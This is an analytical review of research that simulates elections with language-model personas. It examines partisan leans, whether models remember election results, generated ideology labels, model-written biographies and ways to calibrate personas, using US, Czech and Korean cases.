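The three prompts compare slightly differently on calling states than on the bias metric. Calls are scored by AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For plain calls of a winner, the AUC is the average of the proportions of Republican and Democratic states called correctly. Trump won 8 of these 21 states and Biden 13. With one miss on each side, the label prompt scores (7/8 + 12/13) / 2, or 0.90, which matches the reported figure. The demographic prompt's 0.69 is consistent with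 calling all 13 Democratic states correctly but only 3 of the 8 Republican ones, and the background prompt's 0.62 with all 13 and only 2 of the 8.

The background prompt had a smaller average error but still seems to have called one fewer state correctly. This can happen if most of the improvement comes in states where it doesn't change the predicted winner. For example, raising the predicted Republican share in California from 5 to 25 percent removes a lot of error but leaves the state Democratic.

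The label prompt's average error of 0.34 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers changed the prompt design when the previous version failed on these same states in the 2020 election, so they could have stopped at a version that happened to fit. Second, the synthetic people represent residents, while the official result counts only those who voted. Even a simulation that predicted everyone's preference correctly would probably miss the result, so an average error this close to zero must involve some luck or some errors that cancel out.

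### The 2024 election

Yu, Ye and colleagues repeated the state simulations for 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With the simpler prompts, the results leaned Democratic, although Republicans won. On these personas, the error favored Democrats in both elections, regardless of who won, as we would expect if the models had a standing preference for Democrats.

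This doesn't contradict the reversal in the ANES data, because the ANES runs cover 2016 and 2020, the state runs cover 2020 and 2024, and both leaned Democratic in 2020, the only year they share. If a state simulation of 2016 erred toward the Republicans, that would suggest that the election year matters. An error toward the Democrats would suggest that the Republican surplus in 2016 had something to do with the ANES personas. The elections also differ in whether the model was trained on their results. Yu, Weng and colleagues give 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, so its training data included the results of 2016 and 2020 but not 2024.

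Other researchers have found a Democratic lean for 2024 too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FlockVote*, simulated 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states. They chose a Chinese model, Qwen-Max, in the hope of avoiding the political biases of American ones. Their personas had eight traits, including religion, but no party or ideology. Trump came out ahead in six of the seven states, and Harris won Nevada by 0.17 points. (In reality Trump won all seven.)

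That simulation appears to avoid a skew without using an ideology label, but its prompt also contained summaries of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same eight traits without the summaries, Harris led in all four swing states they tried. In Pennsylvania she led by 49.2 to 40.8 percent, which gives Trump about 45 percent of the two-party vote. With the summaries, Trump won the state. Other settings also changed, including the randomness of the answers, so the summaries may not account for all of the difference.

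If three short policy summaries can move a swing state by 5 points, whoever writes them has a lot of influence over the result. The 2024 race also influenced the choice of traits. Zhou and colleagues justify including religion partly because it brought the simulation closer to polls from September 2024 and reduced the model's Democratic lean. Getting six of seven states right therefore partly reflects how well they had adjusted the method. It is also not a demanding test, because the seven states were close and tend to move together.

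The lean has persisted in more recent systems. *General Decision Models* (2026) covers models that give a probability for each option instead of writing out an answer, which takes little enough computation to make simulating a whole electorate practical. One of them, SII-Decision-27B, predicted the 2024 winner in 47 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), one more than ElectionSim, a conventional simulation, but with vote-share errors about twice as large. Every run overestimated Harris's share, by two to six points on average, including a run of another decision model, Jev, on demographics alone. That is much less than the skew Yu, Ye and colleagues found in their simplest 2020 runs, but still enough to reverse a close election.

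### How an inferred label can correct a total

Adding a generated label moved the 2020 state results by 15 points, even though the label contains no new information about the person. This can happen because the votes a model gives under each label may not average to the answer it gives without one.

Suppose GPT-4o never votes Republican for a certain description when asked directly. When asked about ideology instead, it calls 40 percent of these people liberal, 20 percent moderate and 40 percent conservative. Given those labels, it votes Republican for 2 percent of the liberals, 40 percent of the moderates and 98 percent of the conservatives. The new Republican share is

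0.40 × 2 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.40 × 98 = 48 percent.

The share has gone from 0 to 48 percent without the model receiving any new information about anyone. The total improves if the model estimates how conservative a group is more accurately than it predicts how the group votes, or if it gives similar people different ideology labels but predicts the same vote for all of them.

The drawback is in predicting individual votes. In the earlier group of 100 people with identical descriptions, 55 voted Republican. Answering "Republican" for everyone gets 55 votes right but overstates the Republican share by 45 points.

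Now suppose the model randomly labels 55 of them conservative and 45 liberal, then predicts a Republican vote for each conservative and a Democratic vote for each liberal. The predicted Republican share is exactly right, so the whole 45-point error is gone. But because the labels are random, on average only 55 percent of those labelled conservative really voted Republican (30.25 people), and only 45 percent of those labelled liberal really voted Democratic (20.25 people). The expected number of correct predictions is 50.5, which makes the model slightly worse at predicting individual votes than it was before.

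Predicting votes from respondents' own ideological labels can be much more accurate. In the earlier split, 50 of the 60 conservatives and 5 of the 40 liberals voted Republican. Predicting that every conservative votes Republican and every liberal votes Democratic is therefore correct for 50 conservatives and 35 liberals.

| Method | Republican share | Error in share | Expected correct votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
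| "Republican" for everyone | 100% | +45 | 55 |
| Random labels in the true proportion | 55% | 0 | 50.5 |
| Respondents' own labels | 60% | +5 | 85 |

On the share alone, the random labels beat the real ones.

Random labels never improve average individual accuracy in a group like this. If a proportion p of identical people voted Republican, always predicting the more common vote is right for a proportion p or 1 − p of them, whichever is larger. Assigning labels at random in the true proportion is right for p² + (1 − p)² of them on average. At p = 0.9, the first method gets 90 votes out of 100 right and the second gets 82.

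Real personas differ, and a good model will call a churchgoing farmer conservative more often than a young city-dweller. To the extent that generated labels follow such differences, they can improve individual votes as well as the total. Only the ANES data could show how much they do, because each simulated vote there has a reported vote to compare it with, whereas the synthetic people in the state simulations never voted. The most impressive result from the state simulations, the fall in bias to 0.34 points, is equally compatible with well-chosen labels and with labels that are little better than random.

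A more direct remedy, for a researcher who only wants the total, is to ask for probabilities. A model that gives each of the 100 people a 55 percent chance of voting Republican produces the right share without identifying which of them will. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) did this for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*. They asked four OpenAI models for each respondent's probability of voting and, for those who vote, the probability of choosing each party. They multiplied the two and added up the results, so one persona could contribute a third of a vote to one party and a fifth to another. The simulated totals came close to the official result, even though the country has many parties and the personas included no party or ideology.

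Asking a model for probabilities helps only if its probabilities reflect uncertainty. GPT-4.1-nano, apparently the smallest model in the Czech study, gave 61 percent of respondents exactly zero probability of voting. Adding up such extreme probabilities is no better than adding up single answers. The 2024 results for decision models also show that probabilities can still lean toward one party.

### Votes that follow the label

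Ideology predicts GPT-4o's simulated votes much more strongly than it predicts real votes. Yu, Ye and colleagues measured this with regressions that hold other traits constant. They report an ideology coefficient of 1.53 for real votes, compared with 4.95 and 7.76 for simulated votes.

Each coefficient in these logistic regressions is the change in the logarithm of the odds of a Republican vote for one step on the predictor. Suppose a voter has even odds, and ideology has the same units in each regression. For real voters, one step in the conservative direction multiplies the odds by about 4.6, which raises the probability of a Republican vote to 82 percent. In the simulations, a coefficient of 4.95 multiplies the odds by about 141 and raises the probability to over 99 percent, while a coefficient of 7.76 raises it to over 99.9 percent. In both simulations, the ideology label almost completely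 determines the vote. The difference between the two simulated coefficients means little, because a logistic coefficient grows without limit as a predictor comes close to separating the outcomes perfectly.

Real voters follow ideology less closely. Trump won 97 percent of conservative Republicans in 2020, according to Pew Research Center, but he also won 79 percent of Republicans who called themselves moderate or liberal. Biden won 91 percent of moderate and conservative Democrats. These figures count people who lean toward a party as members. A simulation that relies mainly on ideology will assign many of these voters to the wrong candidate.

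This may also explain why the label prompt gave almost the same share for 2016 and 2020. If GPT-4o predicts a Republican vote for almost no liberals and almost all conservatives, the Republican share is roughly the proportion of conservatives plus some of the moderates. People's ideology changes slowly, so a simulation tied to it will be steady from one election to the next. This helps when the alternative is a swing of 33 points, but the simulation will miss much of what makes one election different from another.

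Yu, Ye and colleagues found a similar exaggeration for gender, with simulated men and women further apart than real ones. In 2020, men voted for Trump by 50 to 48 percent and women voted for Biden by 55 to 44, according to Pew Research Center. The Republican share of the two-party vote was therefore 51 percent among men and 44 percent among women, a gap of about 7 points. If a model were given only a voter's gender and always picked the more likely candidate, every man would vote for Trump and every woman for Biden, a gap of 100 points. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall Republican share would be 50 percent, within about 2 points of the real share.

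## Remembered election results or a standing party preference

GPT-4o's surplus of Trump votes for 2016 could come from memory. Its training text contains the result and years of articles explaining why people voted for Trump, which may make a Trump vote seem likely for almost any persona. GPT-4o may instead have a standing party preference, though the reversal between 2016 and 2020 counts against a preference being the only cause. Recall and preference could also both contribute.

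### What each explanation predicts

Recall can only affect simulations of elections held before a model's training data ends, so the error for later elections shouldn't depend on who won. A standing party preference should produce the same error before and after the cutoff.

Suppose the two effects add. Let a be the standing party preference in points (positive if it favours Republicans) and b the strength of recall. The signed error is then a + b for a remembered Republican win, a − b for a remembered Democratic win, and a for an election after the training cutoff. With the demographic prompt, GPT-4o's errors for ANES respondents were +15.55 in 2016 and −11.06 in 2020. That gives a = 2.2 and b = 13.3, so recall would account for most of the error. With the background prompt, the errors were +18.68 and −31.18, which gives an a of about −6 and a b of about 25.

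Two unknowns can always fit two elections, so this fit isn't evidence for recall, but it does yield a prediction for 2024. GPT-4o's training data ends before that election, so with similar personas its error should be only about 2 points toward the Republicans or 6 toward the Democrats, depending on the prompt. Yu and colleagues simulated 2024 because their 2020 results might reflect memory. They found a Democratic skew, but they used census personas, so their result doesn't test this prediction.

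A model without the 2024 result may repeat the last election it has data for. Trump's share of the two-party vote rose from about 48 percent in 2020 to about 51 percent in 2024, so a model that repeated 2020 would err by about 3 points toward the Democrats. A slight Democratic preference would look the same as this error in the national total.

If memory of the result explains GPT-4o's 63 percent for Trump in 2016, it must work indirectly, since his real share was far lower. It may, for instance, make his appeal seem broader than it was. In the Czech simulation by Neruda and colleagues, GPT-4.1 came within about 0.5 points per party when asked directly for the 2021 result, while the best persona totals were off by about 2.5 points. A model can evidently recall a result accurately even when its simulated voters don't reproduce it.

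### Changing the candidates

One way to separate the explanations is to change the candidates in a real election, because a model can't remember the result of a contest that never took place. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) did this without personas in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*. They named two candidates, a year and a state in the prompt, and asked what percentage one candidate would win, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The main results probably came from GPT-4o, though the paper doesn't clearly name the model. It gives GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023.

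The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each number, which gave two distributions per state, one for each candidate. They calculated a candidate's chance of winning a state as the probability that a number drawn from that candidate's distribution is higher than one drawn from the opponent's, excluding ties. They then combined the states into a distribution of electoral votes.

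For the real 2020 contest, the average error in a state was 0.45 points for Biden and 0.44 for Trump. No forecaster is that good, so this is clearly recall. For 2024, the model had Harris beating Trump by 303 electoral votes to 235, with a 95 percent chance of winning. (That confidence is too high even on the model's own state forecasts, because the calculation treats the states as independent. If a forecast is wrong about Michigan, it is probably wrong about Wisconsin too.)

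Bradshaw and colleagues then paired each of five Republicans with each of five Democrats in each of the three elections, for a total of 75 contests. The model reproduced Trump's 2016 win but otherwise strongly favoured the Democrats. The lean appeared in swing states, while safe states stayed with their usual party.

The 2016 contests without Trump are the most informative. In these contests, other Republicans did not benefit, as they should have if the model had simply learned that Republicans did well that year. The model's memory of the result seems to depend on Trump's name, and without his name the forecasts lean Democratic. That supports a standing Democratic preference, combined with recall of the result when Trump is named. However, many 2016 polls and forecasts had Clinton ahead, and absorbing them could be enough to make a model lean Democratic for that year.

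The other two years provide less evidence about preference. Democrats won in 2020, so recall of that result could help any Democrat on the ballot. The 2024 forecast also looks like a copy of the 2020 result. The states Biden won had 306 electoral votes in 2020 and 303 after the census changed the allocation, the same number the model gave Harris.

All of this concerns forecasts, and a model may behave differently when it answers as a voter. But the 2016 persona prompts also named Trump. If recall depends on his name, replacing him with another Republican in those prompts should remove much of the surplus. This would be easy to test with the existing ANES personas.

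### Five Korean elections

Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, simulated three presidential and two parliamentary elections in South Korea, mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 5,000 personas came from 2020 census records. Kang gave each one an ideology label, using survey data on people of similar age, sex, region and education, and then adjusted the mix to 26 percent conservative, 48 percent moderate and 26 percent progressive.

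The simulation picked all three presidential winners and overstated each one's share, by 30.2 points in 2017, 3.7 in 2022 and 11.8 in 2025. Remembering the results could explain this, but the simulation also gave both parliamentary elections to the conservatives, who had lost them.

The presidential errors are partly an effect of missing third candidates. In 2017 the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4 percent of the vote but got only 0.9 percent in the simulation, and in 2025 the simulated ballot left out a candidate who won 8.3 percent. Counting only the two main parties, as the Republican share does, gives a fairer comparison. These are the conservative shares calculated that way from Kang's figures, with errors taken before rounding:

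| Election | Winner | Real share | Simulated share | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 presidential | Progressive | 36.9 | 27.8 | −9.1 |
| 2020 parliamentary | Progressive | 45.5 | 50.5 | +5.0 |
| 2022 presidential | Conservative | 50.4 | 52.4 | +1.9 |
| 2024 parliamentary | Progressive | 47.1 | 51.5 | +4.4 |
| 2025 presidential | Progressive | 45.5 | 38.7 | −6.8 |

Neither explanation fits all five rows. A standing party preference should give every error the same sign, but the signs differ. Remembered results should make the 2020 and 2024 errors negative, but they are positive. Remembered results are also an unlikely cause of the 2025 error, because Alibaba first released Qwen3 in April 2025 and the election was in June.

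The prompts for presidential elections named the candidates, while those for parliamentary elections had only entries such as "Democratic Party candidate". This would fit the idea that the model's memory of results depends on names. When Kang reran the 2024 parliamentary election with the real candidates in 244 districts, the progressives did come out ahead, but only by 124 seats to 118, compared with 155 to 86 in reality. Most district candidates are obscure, so the model probably didn't remember their results, and the names may just have given it more information to use.

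Kang explains the parliamentary errors by region, but the conservative surplus needs another cause. Averaged over four models, the simulations gave the progressives roughly 30 points too little in South Jeolla, their stronghold, and the conservatives 25 to 28 points too little in Daegu, one of theirs. Kang argues that this looks like a national conservative tilt because the conservative region, Gyeongsang, has more voters than Jeolla. But if a simulation understates each party in its own stronghold, the conservatives lose more votes because their stronghold is larger.

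#### What the prompt changes

Kang also tried a plain prompt, which gave the model only demographics and told it to vote as a Korean voter. Averaged over two models and five elections, 82 percent of the moderate personas voted progressive, compared with 59 percent under the full method. With the plain prompt, both models also predicted a progressive win in 2022, when the progressives lost. In Qwen3's simulation of that election, 98 percent of moderates voted progressive. If Qwen3 had memorized the 2022 result, this had little effect on its simulated votes.

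A stable party preference can't explain this strong lean toward the progressives, because in 2024 only 2 percent of Qwen3's moderates voted progressive. The progressives won that election, so with the plain prompt Qwen3 leaned heavily toward the loser twice, in opposite directions. Perhaps the model gives the two parties similar probabilities for a typical moderate but almost always returns the likelier one, so a small change in the prompt flips nearly the whole group.

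Kang tested recall more directly with the 2017 election, suspecting that Ahn did badly in the simulation because the model had learned from its training text that he lost. In the new test, Kang put Ahn first on the list, described his pledges in as much detail as those of the two main candidates, and presented the election as the three-way race that polls had shown. Ahn's share rose from 0.9 to 18.8 percent, and the winner's fell from 71.2 to 52.7 percent. The winner's actual share was 41.1 percent, so the simulation's overestimate shrank by more than half, even though the model's training data had not changed.

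That makes recall less likely as the main cause of the 2017 error but doesn't rule it out. A favourable description of Ahn could outweigh the model's recall of his defeat. Kang also changed the order, the pledges and the context together, so part of the gain may come from listing Ahn first.

#### Preferences that differ by model

A preference may also be specific to one model. In the 2025 presidential election, the conservative candidate won 41.2 percent of the vote. EXAONE 4.0, a model from the Korean company LG, gave him 58.4 percent, while Qwen3 gave him 38.7 percent. EXAONE got that election wrong but predicted both parliamentary elections correctly, while Qwen3 got the presidential election right and both parliamentary elections wrong. The direction isn't always progressive either. In American simulations, Llama leaned Republican for 2012, which Democrats won.

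### Simulations of 2024

Simulations of elections held after a model's training cutoff should give the cleanest evidence of party preference. One example is the 2024 simulation in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*. After incomplete records were dropped, its ANES sample had 2,882 people, of whom 1,532 voted for Harris and 1,289 for Trump.

From demographics alone, GPT-4.1 predicted 61.0 percent of the individual votes correctly. A logistic regression got 64.8 percent right, and predicting Harris for everyone would have got 53.2 percent. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the regression is small, so most of the difficulty is probably that the personas' ten traits aren't enough to predict a vote reliably. Accuracy doesn't show which party the errors favoured, so it can't be used to tell remembered election results from a standing party preference.

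The same study also had GPT-4.1 vote as 1,000 personas in each of nine states. The personas were described by little more than age, sex, race and state. GPT-4.1 got every winner right except Nevada's, but it exaggerated the margins. In California, 98.2 percent of personas voted for Harris and none for Trump, who won 38.5 percent of the actual vote. In Wyoming, the exaggeration favoured Trump. A standing party preference would push both states toward the same party, so the main error is that GPT-4.1 picks the likelier vote too often. It also gave Pennsylvania to Trump, although Biden won the state in 2020, so it was not just repeating the 2020 results.

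#### About 330,000 simulated voters

*General Decision Models* comes close to comparing models from before and after the election. The researchers used their model SII-Decision-27B to run ElectionSim, which originally used GPT-4o-mini. Each of about 330,000 personas, one per thousand people, had a state, five demographic traits and recent posts from a real social-media user. The model gave each persona's probability of voting for Harris, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by state.

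*General Decision Models* reports that SII-Decision-27B overestimates Harris's share by an average of 3.73 points, compared with 2.31 points for GPT-4o-mini. SII-Decision-27B builds on Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, so its training text almost certainly includes Trump's 2024 victory. GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023. If remembering the result made a model favour the winner, SII-Decision-27B should have leaned less Democratic than GPT-4o-mini. Weighting states by their number of simulated voters, which reduces the influence of small states, still leaves the newer model's overestimate at about 3 points.

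This is fairly good evidence against a strong general effect of recall, and it fits a standing Democratic preference better. But the models come from different companies, and SII-Decision-27B gives probabilities, while GPT-4o-mini wrote out a vote. The shared lean could also come from the personas. If the social-media users were more Democratic than other people with the same demographics, even a perfect model would overestimate Harris's share.

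The state results also don't look uniformly skewed toward one party. All four of SII-Decision-27B's wrong calls gave Harris a state that Trump won: Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wyoming. In Wyoming it gave her 60.3 percent of the vote, when she actually got 26.5 percent. But it understated her share by 5.8 points in Arizona and 3.4 in Georgia. Both models gave those two states to Trump although Biden had won them in 2020, so neither was simply copying that year's results.

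The demographics-only run with Jev drew its personas from a different pool and also leaned Democratic, which makes it less likely that the social-media posts caused the lean. In that run, liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats defected to Trump. This could reflect a preference for Democrats, but confirming that would require comparing these rates with how often real voters defected in 2024.

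#### A lean that survives slanted prompts

The best evidence for a standing preference comes from simulations of Georgia voters. When Zhou and colleagues gave the simulated voters no information about the campaign, most of the models they tested leaned strongly toward Harris. Biden won Georgia by about a quarter of a point in 2020, so a model relying on that result should have produced a near tie. Qwen-Max stayed strongly Democratic even with prompts that described Trump more favourably. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also suggests a standing preference, as it found a similar Democratic drift for 2016, 2020 and 2024 when models wrote more of the personas' details.

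A Democratic preference is a reasonable explanation for much of the 2024 error, at least for some models, but it can't explain why GPT-4o gave Trump 63 percent for 2016. Recall of the election result remains a plausible explanation for that, though there is little evidence for it, and the flag and state entries in the 2016 personas may have contributed.

### The missing before-and-after test

To settle the matter, a study could simulate one election, using the same personas and prompt, on two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes the result. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), which predicts votes in the 2017 German election, calls for tests on elections after the training cutoff, and Neruda and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on successive model versions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) comes close to such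 a test with Swiss referendums. Models agreed with the results about as often for referendums held after the models' release as for those held before, but the samples were small and the two periods covered different votes.

GPT-3, whose training data couldn't have included the 2020 result, overstated Trump's share among ANES respondents by 6.0 points. GPT-4o, which had the result in its training data, overstated it by 5.6 points when given the respondents' own ideology labels. Having the result in the training data seems to have made little difference, but the comparison is crude because the prompts differed and GPT-3 was also given each person's party. It also doesn't cover personas without political information, where the skew is largest.

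A proper test could use the 2024 ANES respondents, leaving out their party and ideology, and compare an open model trained on text up to mid-2024 with a copy trained further on text up to 2025. Asking both versions who won would confirm that only the copy has learned the result. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't serve as this pair because both cutoffs fall before the election, but they would make a useful control, since recall of the 2024 result can't explain any difference between them.

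Further training might also shift the model's politics in general. To allow for this, researchers could run both versions on 2020 as well, an election that both have in their training data. If e is the signed error, the effect of the new result is roughly

[e(later, 2024) − e(earlier, 2024)] − [e(later, 2020) − e(earlier, 2020)].

Suppose the earlier version's errors are −4 points for 2024 and −10 for 2020, and the later version's are +5 and −9. The 2024 error has moved 9 points toward the Republicans, and the 2020 error has moved 1 point in the same direction. Subtracting the 2020 shift from the 2024 shift gives 8 points attributable to the new result and the coverage that came with it.

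The later text also contains real information about who voted for Trump in 2024, so movement toward the winner isn't necessarily a fault. If that information moved the error from −4 to 0, the simulation would have improved. In this example the simulation overshoots to +5, the kind of error GPT-4o made for 2016. Replacing Trump and Harris with invented candidates in both versions would then show how much of the overshoot depends on their names.

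## Personas whose details are written by the model

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues found that the more of each persona the model wrote, the further the simulated vote moved toward the Democrats. By contrast, a generated ideology label brought GPT-4o's vote totals much closer to the real ones. Their position paper argues that researchers currently build personas by ad hoc methods and need a rigorous science of persona generation. (This is a different team from the one behind *Political-LLM*, whose first author is another Li.)

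### Four kinds of persona

The study compares four kinds of persona, each leaving more to the model than the one before. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | What the persona contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census | Attributes sampled from census data | Woman, 46, Ohio |
| Objective | Factual attributes added by the model | Office manager, rents her home |
| Subjective | Outlook and loyalties added by the model, including political affiliation | Moderate, independent, values family |
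| Descriptive | A free description by the model | A paragraph about her life and character |

For the subjective personas, the model picks the person's ideology and party from fixed lists, much as GPT-4o picked from a seven-point scale. It has no such lists to choose from for the descriptive personas.

Li, Chen and colleagues used six open models, which anyone can download, to produce about a million personas. The personas voted in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and answered more than 500 opinion questions. Each simulation had 1,000 personas per state, so the margin of sampling error in a state is about 3 percentage points.

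For the opinion questions, the researchers used an alignment score, which is one minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times how far they move. Suppose a question has three possible answers, placed at 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Answers (%) | Disagree (0) | Neutral (0.5) | Agree (1) | Distance | Score |
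| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 40 | 20 | 40 | | |
| Simulation A | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Simulation B | 10 | 20 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Simulation C | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Simulations A and B both misplace 30 percent of the answers, but those in A are only half as far off. B and C have the same score although they err in opposite directions. The score can therefore show that opinions are wrong, but we need the election results to see which side the error favours.

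### The drift toward the Democrats

In the 2024 simulation, the Democratic share grew as the model wrote more of the persona. With free-form descriptions, every simulated state voted Democratic, including Wyoming. Harris actually won about 27 percent of the two-party vote there, so the simulation was off by more than 23 points, far more than sampling error could explain.

The simulations drifted left for both the 2016 and 2020 elections, so the drift isn't a skew toward the winner. It also persisted when one model wrote the personas and another simulated the votes, so it doesn't depend on a model reading its own writing. Much of the lean must therefore be in the persona text. But Yi-34B leaned right, so the direction depends at least partly on the model.

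Li, Chen and colleagues also measured the personas' sentiment (how positive the wording is) and subjectivity (how much they express feeling and opinion instead of fact). Both rose as the model wrote more. A cheerful biography may leave out grievances that lead some people to vote Republican, such as a lost job or high prices, but this is only a guess because tone and political content changed together. Rewriting the same biographies in a flat tone, with party and ideology held fixed, would show how much tone matters.

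The models may also invent too many liberals. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of people, given only a gender, race or age group, or a name that suggested one. Given only names, GPT-4o-mini made 499 of 500 men and all 500 women liberal. Llama 3.1 70B made more than 90 percent of each group liberal.

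When the prompt said that the person was a Baby Boomer, Llama 3.1 70B always made that person conservative. It did not reproduce the mix of political views found among real Baby Boomers, or among real men and women. A set of such profiles will therefore lean toward the politics that the model assigns to the most common descriptions in the set.

#### Why invented details should not change the total

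A consistent model would give the same vote total with or without these details, because it invents them, like generated labels, from the background it was given. If adding them shifts the total, the people the model writes about don't match its own predictions of how people with that background vote.

Small partisan leans in the details could add up. Suppose a persona's background gives even odds of voting for either party, and the model adds ten details that are each 1.2 times as common among Democrats as among Republicans. If the voting step treats the details as independent evidence, the odds of a Democratic vote become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and the probability rises from 50 to 86 percent. One such detail would raise it only to about 55 percent. This might be why a biography adds so much more skew than a label, though nobody has measured how much each detail contributes.

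### One label compared with a biography

In the 2020 state simulations by Yu and colleagues, a model-generated label reduced the signed bias metric to 0.34 points. Several differences between the two studies might explain why one kind of generated political detail helped and the other hurt.

A fixed scale is not enough to prevent the drift, although open text may make it worse. The subjective personas took their ideology and party from fixed lists, and the Democratic share was already rising at that stage.

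The prompts also differed. Yu and colleagues showed GPT-4o the year and both parties' agendas before asking for an ideology. A reminder of what each party stands for might make a conservative answer more likely. Results from GPT-4o-mini give this idea some support. The model labeled almost everyone liberal in Wang and colleagues' study, but its labels clustered on the conservative side in *Political-LLM*, where the procedure included the agendas. The personas also differed between these two studies, though, so the agendas may not be the reason.

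Differences between models are less convincing as a full explanation. GPT-4o is not an open model, so it wasn't among the six that produced the drift. But Llama 3.1 70B came close to the true 2016 total with its own labels in *Political-LLM*, and it was also among the models that made over 90 percent of men and women liberal in the profiles they wrote.

We can largely dismiss the choice of benchmark as an explanation. The label studies used either the votes that ANES respondents reported or official results, and these differed by about 1 point in 2016 and 7 points in 2020. Neither gap is nearly large enough to turn Wyoming Democratic.

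None of these experiments varies one difference while keeping the rest fixed. Yu and colleagues tested the agendas separately, but they measured the effect on votes without a label, not on the labels themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues used one model to write the personas and another to vote, which rules out one explanation for the drift but doesn't show why a single label avoids it.

A direct test could use the 2016 ANES respondents and one model. In four conditions, the model would generate either a label or a biography for each respondent, with or without the party agendas in the prompt. In a fifth, it would be given the respondent's real ideology and write a biography based on it. If the vote still shifted toward the Democrats in the fifth condition, the cause would have to be something other than the model's choice of ideology, such as the biography's tone or other details.

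### Detail that the model did not invent

Li, Chen and colleagues made the personas longer and more dependent on the model at the same time. Other studies suggest that detail itself is not the main problem, though accurate detail can also shift the simulated vote.

In a simulation of the 2020 election without policy summaries, Zhou and colleagues added education, taken from census data, to six other traits. The simulated Republican share fell from 45.4 to 41.9 percent in Georgia, where the true figure was 49.9 percent, and by about a point in California and Michigan. This made the vote share less accurate in all three states, but they count the change as an improvement because the simulation then picked the correct winner in Wisconsin. Adding religion to a simulation of the 2024 election raised the Republican share by 1 to 2 points in each of six states. The direction of the shift evidently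 depends on which trait is added, even if no model wrote it.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, described the same 20 people at several levels of detail, from a single sentence giving an occupation to a profile with a biography of about 150 words. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions as these people, and Yao measured how widely their opinions ranged. The occupation sentence accounted for most of the increase in range over using no persona. Adding a name, age, race and similar facts didn't consistently widen the range and narrowed it on some models. But on all seven, the full biographies produced a somewhat wider range than the 60-word profiles, the next most detailed level.

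So a long description doesn't have to make everyone sound alike. We can't tell from the experiment whether the opinions were realistic or which party they favoured, and 20 people are too few to represent an electorate.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Personality scores came closer to human norms as profiles became more detailed and realistic, and the paper attributes many of the usual faults of simulated people to a lack of detail. But the final experiment used detailed data from real people, and the study measured personality rather than votes. The result is compatible with the Democratic drift if detail improves simulations when it comes from real people but worsens them when a model invents it.

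### Calibrating generated attributes

If models invent too many liberal personas, matching the personas' demographics to the population doesn't seem to be enough on its own to fix the problem. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 20,000 personas from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a collection built to match the American census, with 20,000 from PersonaHub, which isn't meant to mirror any particular population. Both sets gave mostly left-libertarian answers on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. The comparison includes no human answers, so it shows a lean but not the size of any error.

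Calibrating ideology itself is simple in principle. Each persona gets a weight equal to the known share of people with its ideology label divided by the share of generated personas with that label. Suppose a model makes 60 percent of personas liberal, 20 percent moderate and 20 percent conservative, but the true shares in the population are 25, 35 and 40 percent. If 5 percent of the liberal personas, 45 percent of the moderates and 95 percent of the conservatives vote Republican, the Republican share is 31 percent before weighting and 55 percent after it.

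However, weighting can't make up for people the model never wrote. GPT-4o-mini's profiles from male names included one conservative in 500. If conservatives should make up 35 percent, that one profile would have to stand for 175 men. Weighting also leaves the biographies unchanged, so a cheerful conservative with liberal tastes may still vote Democratic. Li, Chen and colleagues have released their personas, so anyone could reweight them by ideology and check whether the drift disappears.

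#### Selecting personas by their answers

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, used a more elaborate version of this weighting. They had a model summarise real social-media users' posts into more than 160,000 personas, which then completed a personality questionnaire. They estimated how common each pattern of answers was among a million people and among the personas, and kept the 70 percent of personas whose patterns were most common among people relative to personas. They then sampled more often from the personas whose answers were closest to human ones.

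This method reduced the mismatch with human answers on seven sets of questions, compared with existing collections of personas. It can compensate for some of the model's errors in reading a persona, because it selects personas by how the model answers for them. But Hu and colleagues didn't simulate an election, and their reference group came from 223 countries and regions, so a sample with a realistic mix of personalities could still contain too many Democrats.

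#### Calibration in simulated elections

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SocioVerse*, come closer to a test with votes. They based their American personas on real users of X and used classifiers to infer each user's traits, including party and ideology. The classifiers were trained on labels that language models had proposed and people had corrected. The researchers then fitted the mix of traits to census data and the 2020 ANES by iterative proportional fitting, which rescales a table to match the totals for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

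For 2024, the two best models, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, each predicted 92 percent of the state contests correctly, with typical errors in vote share of 3.7 and 4.6 points. These are good results, but the personas included each voter's party, which makes the vote much easier to predict.

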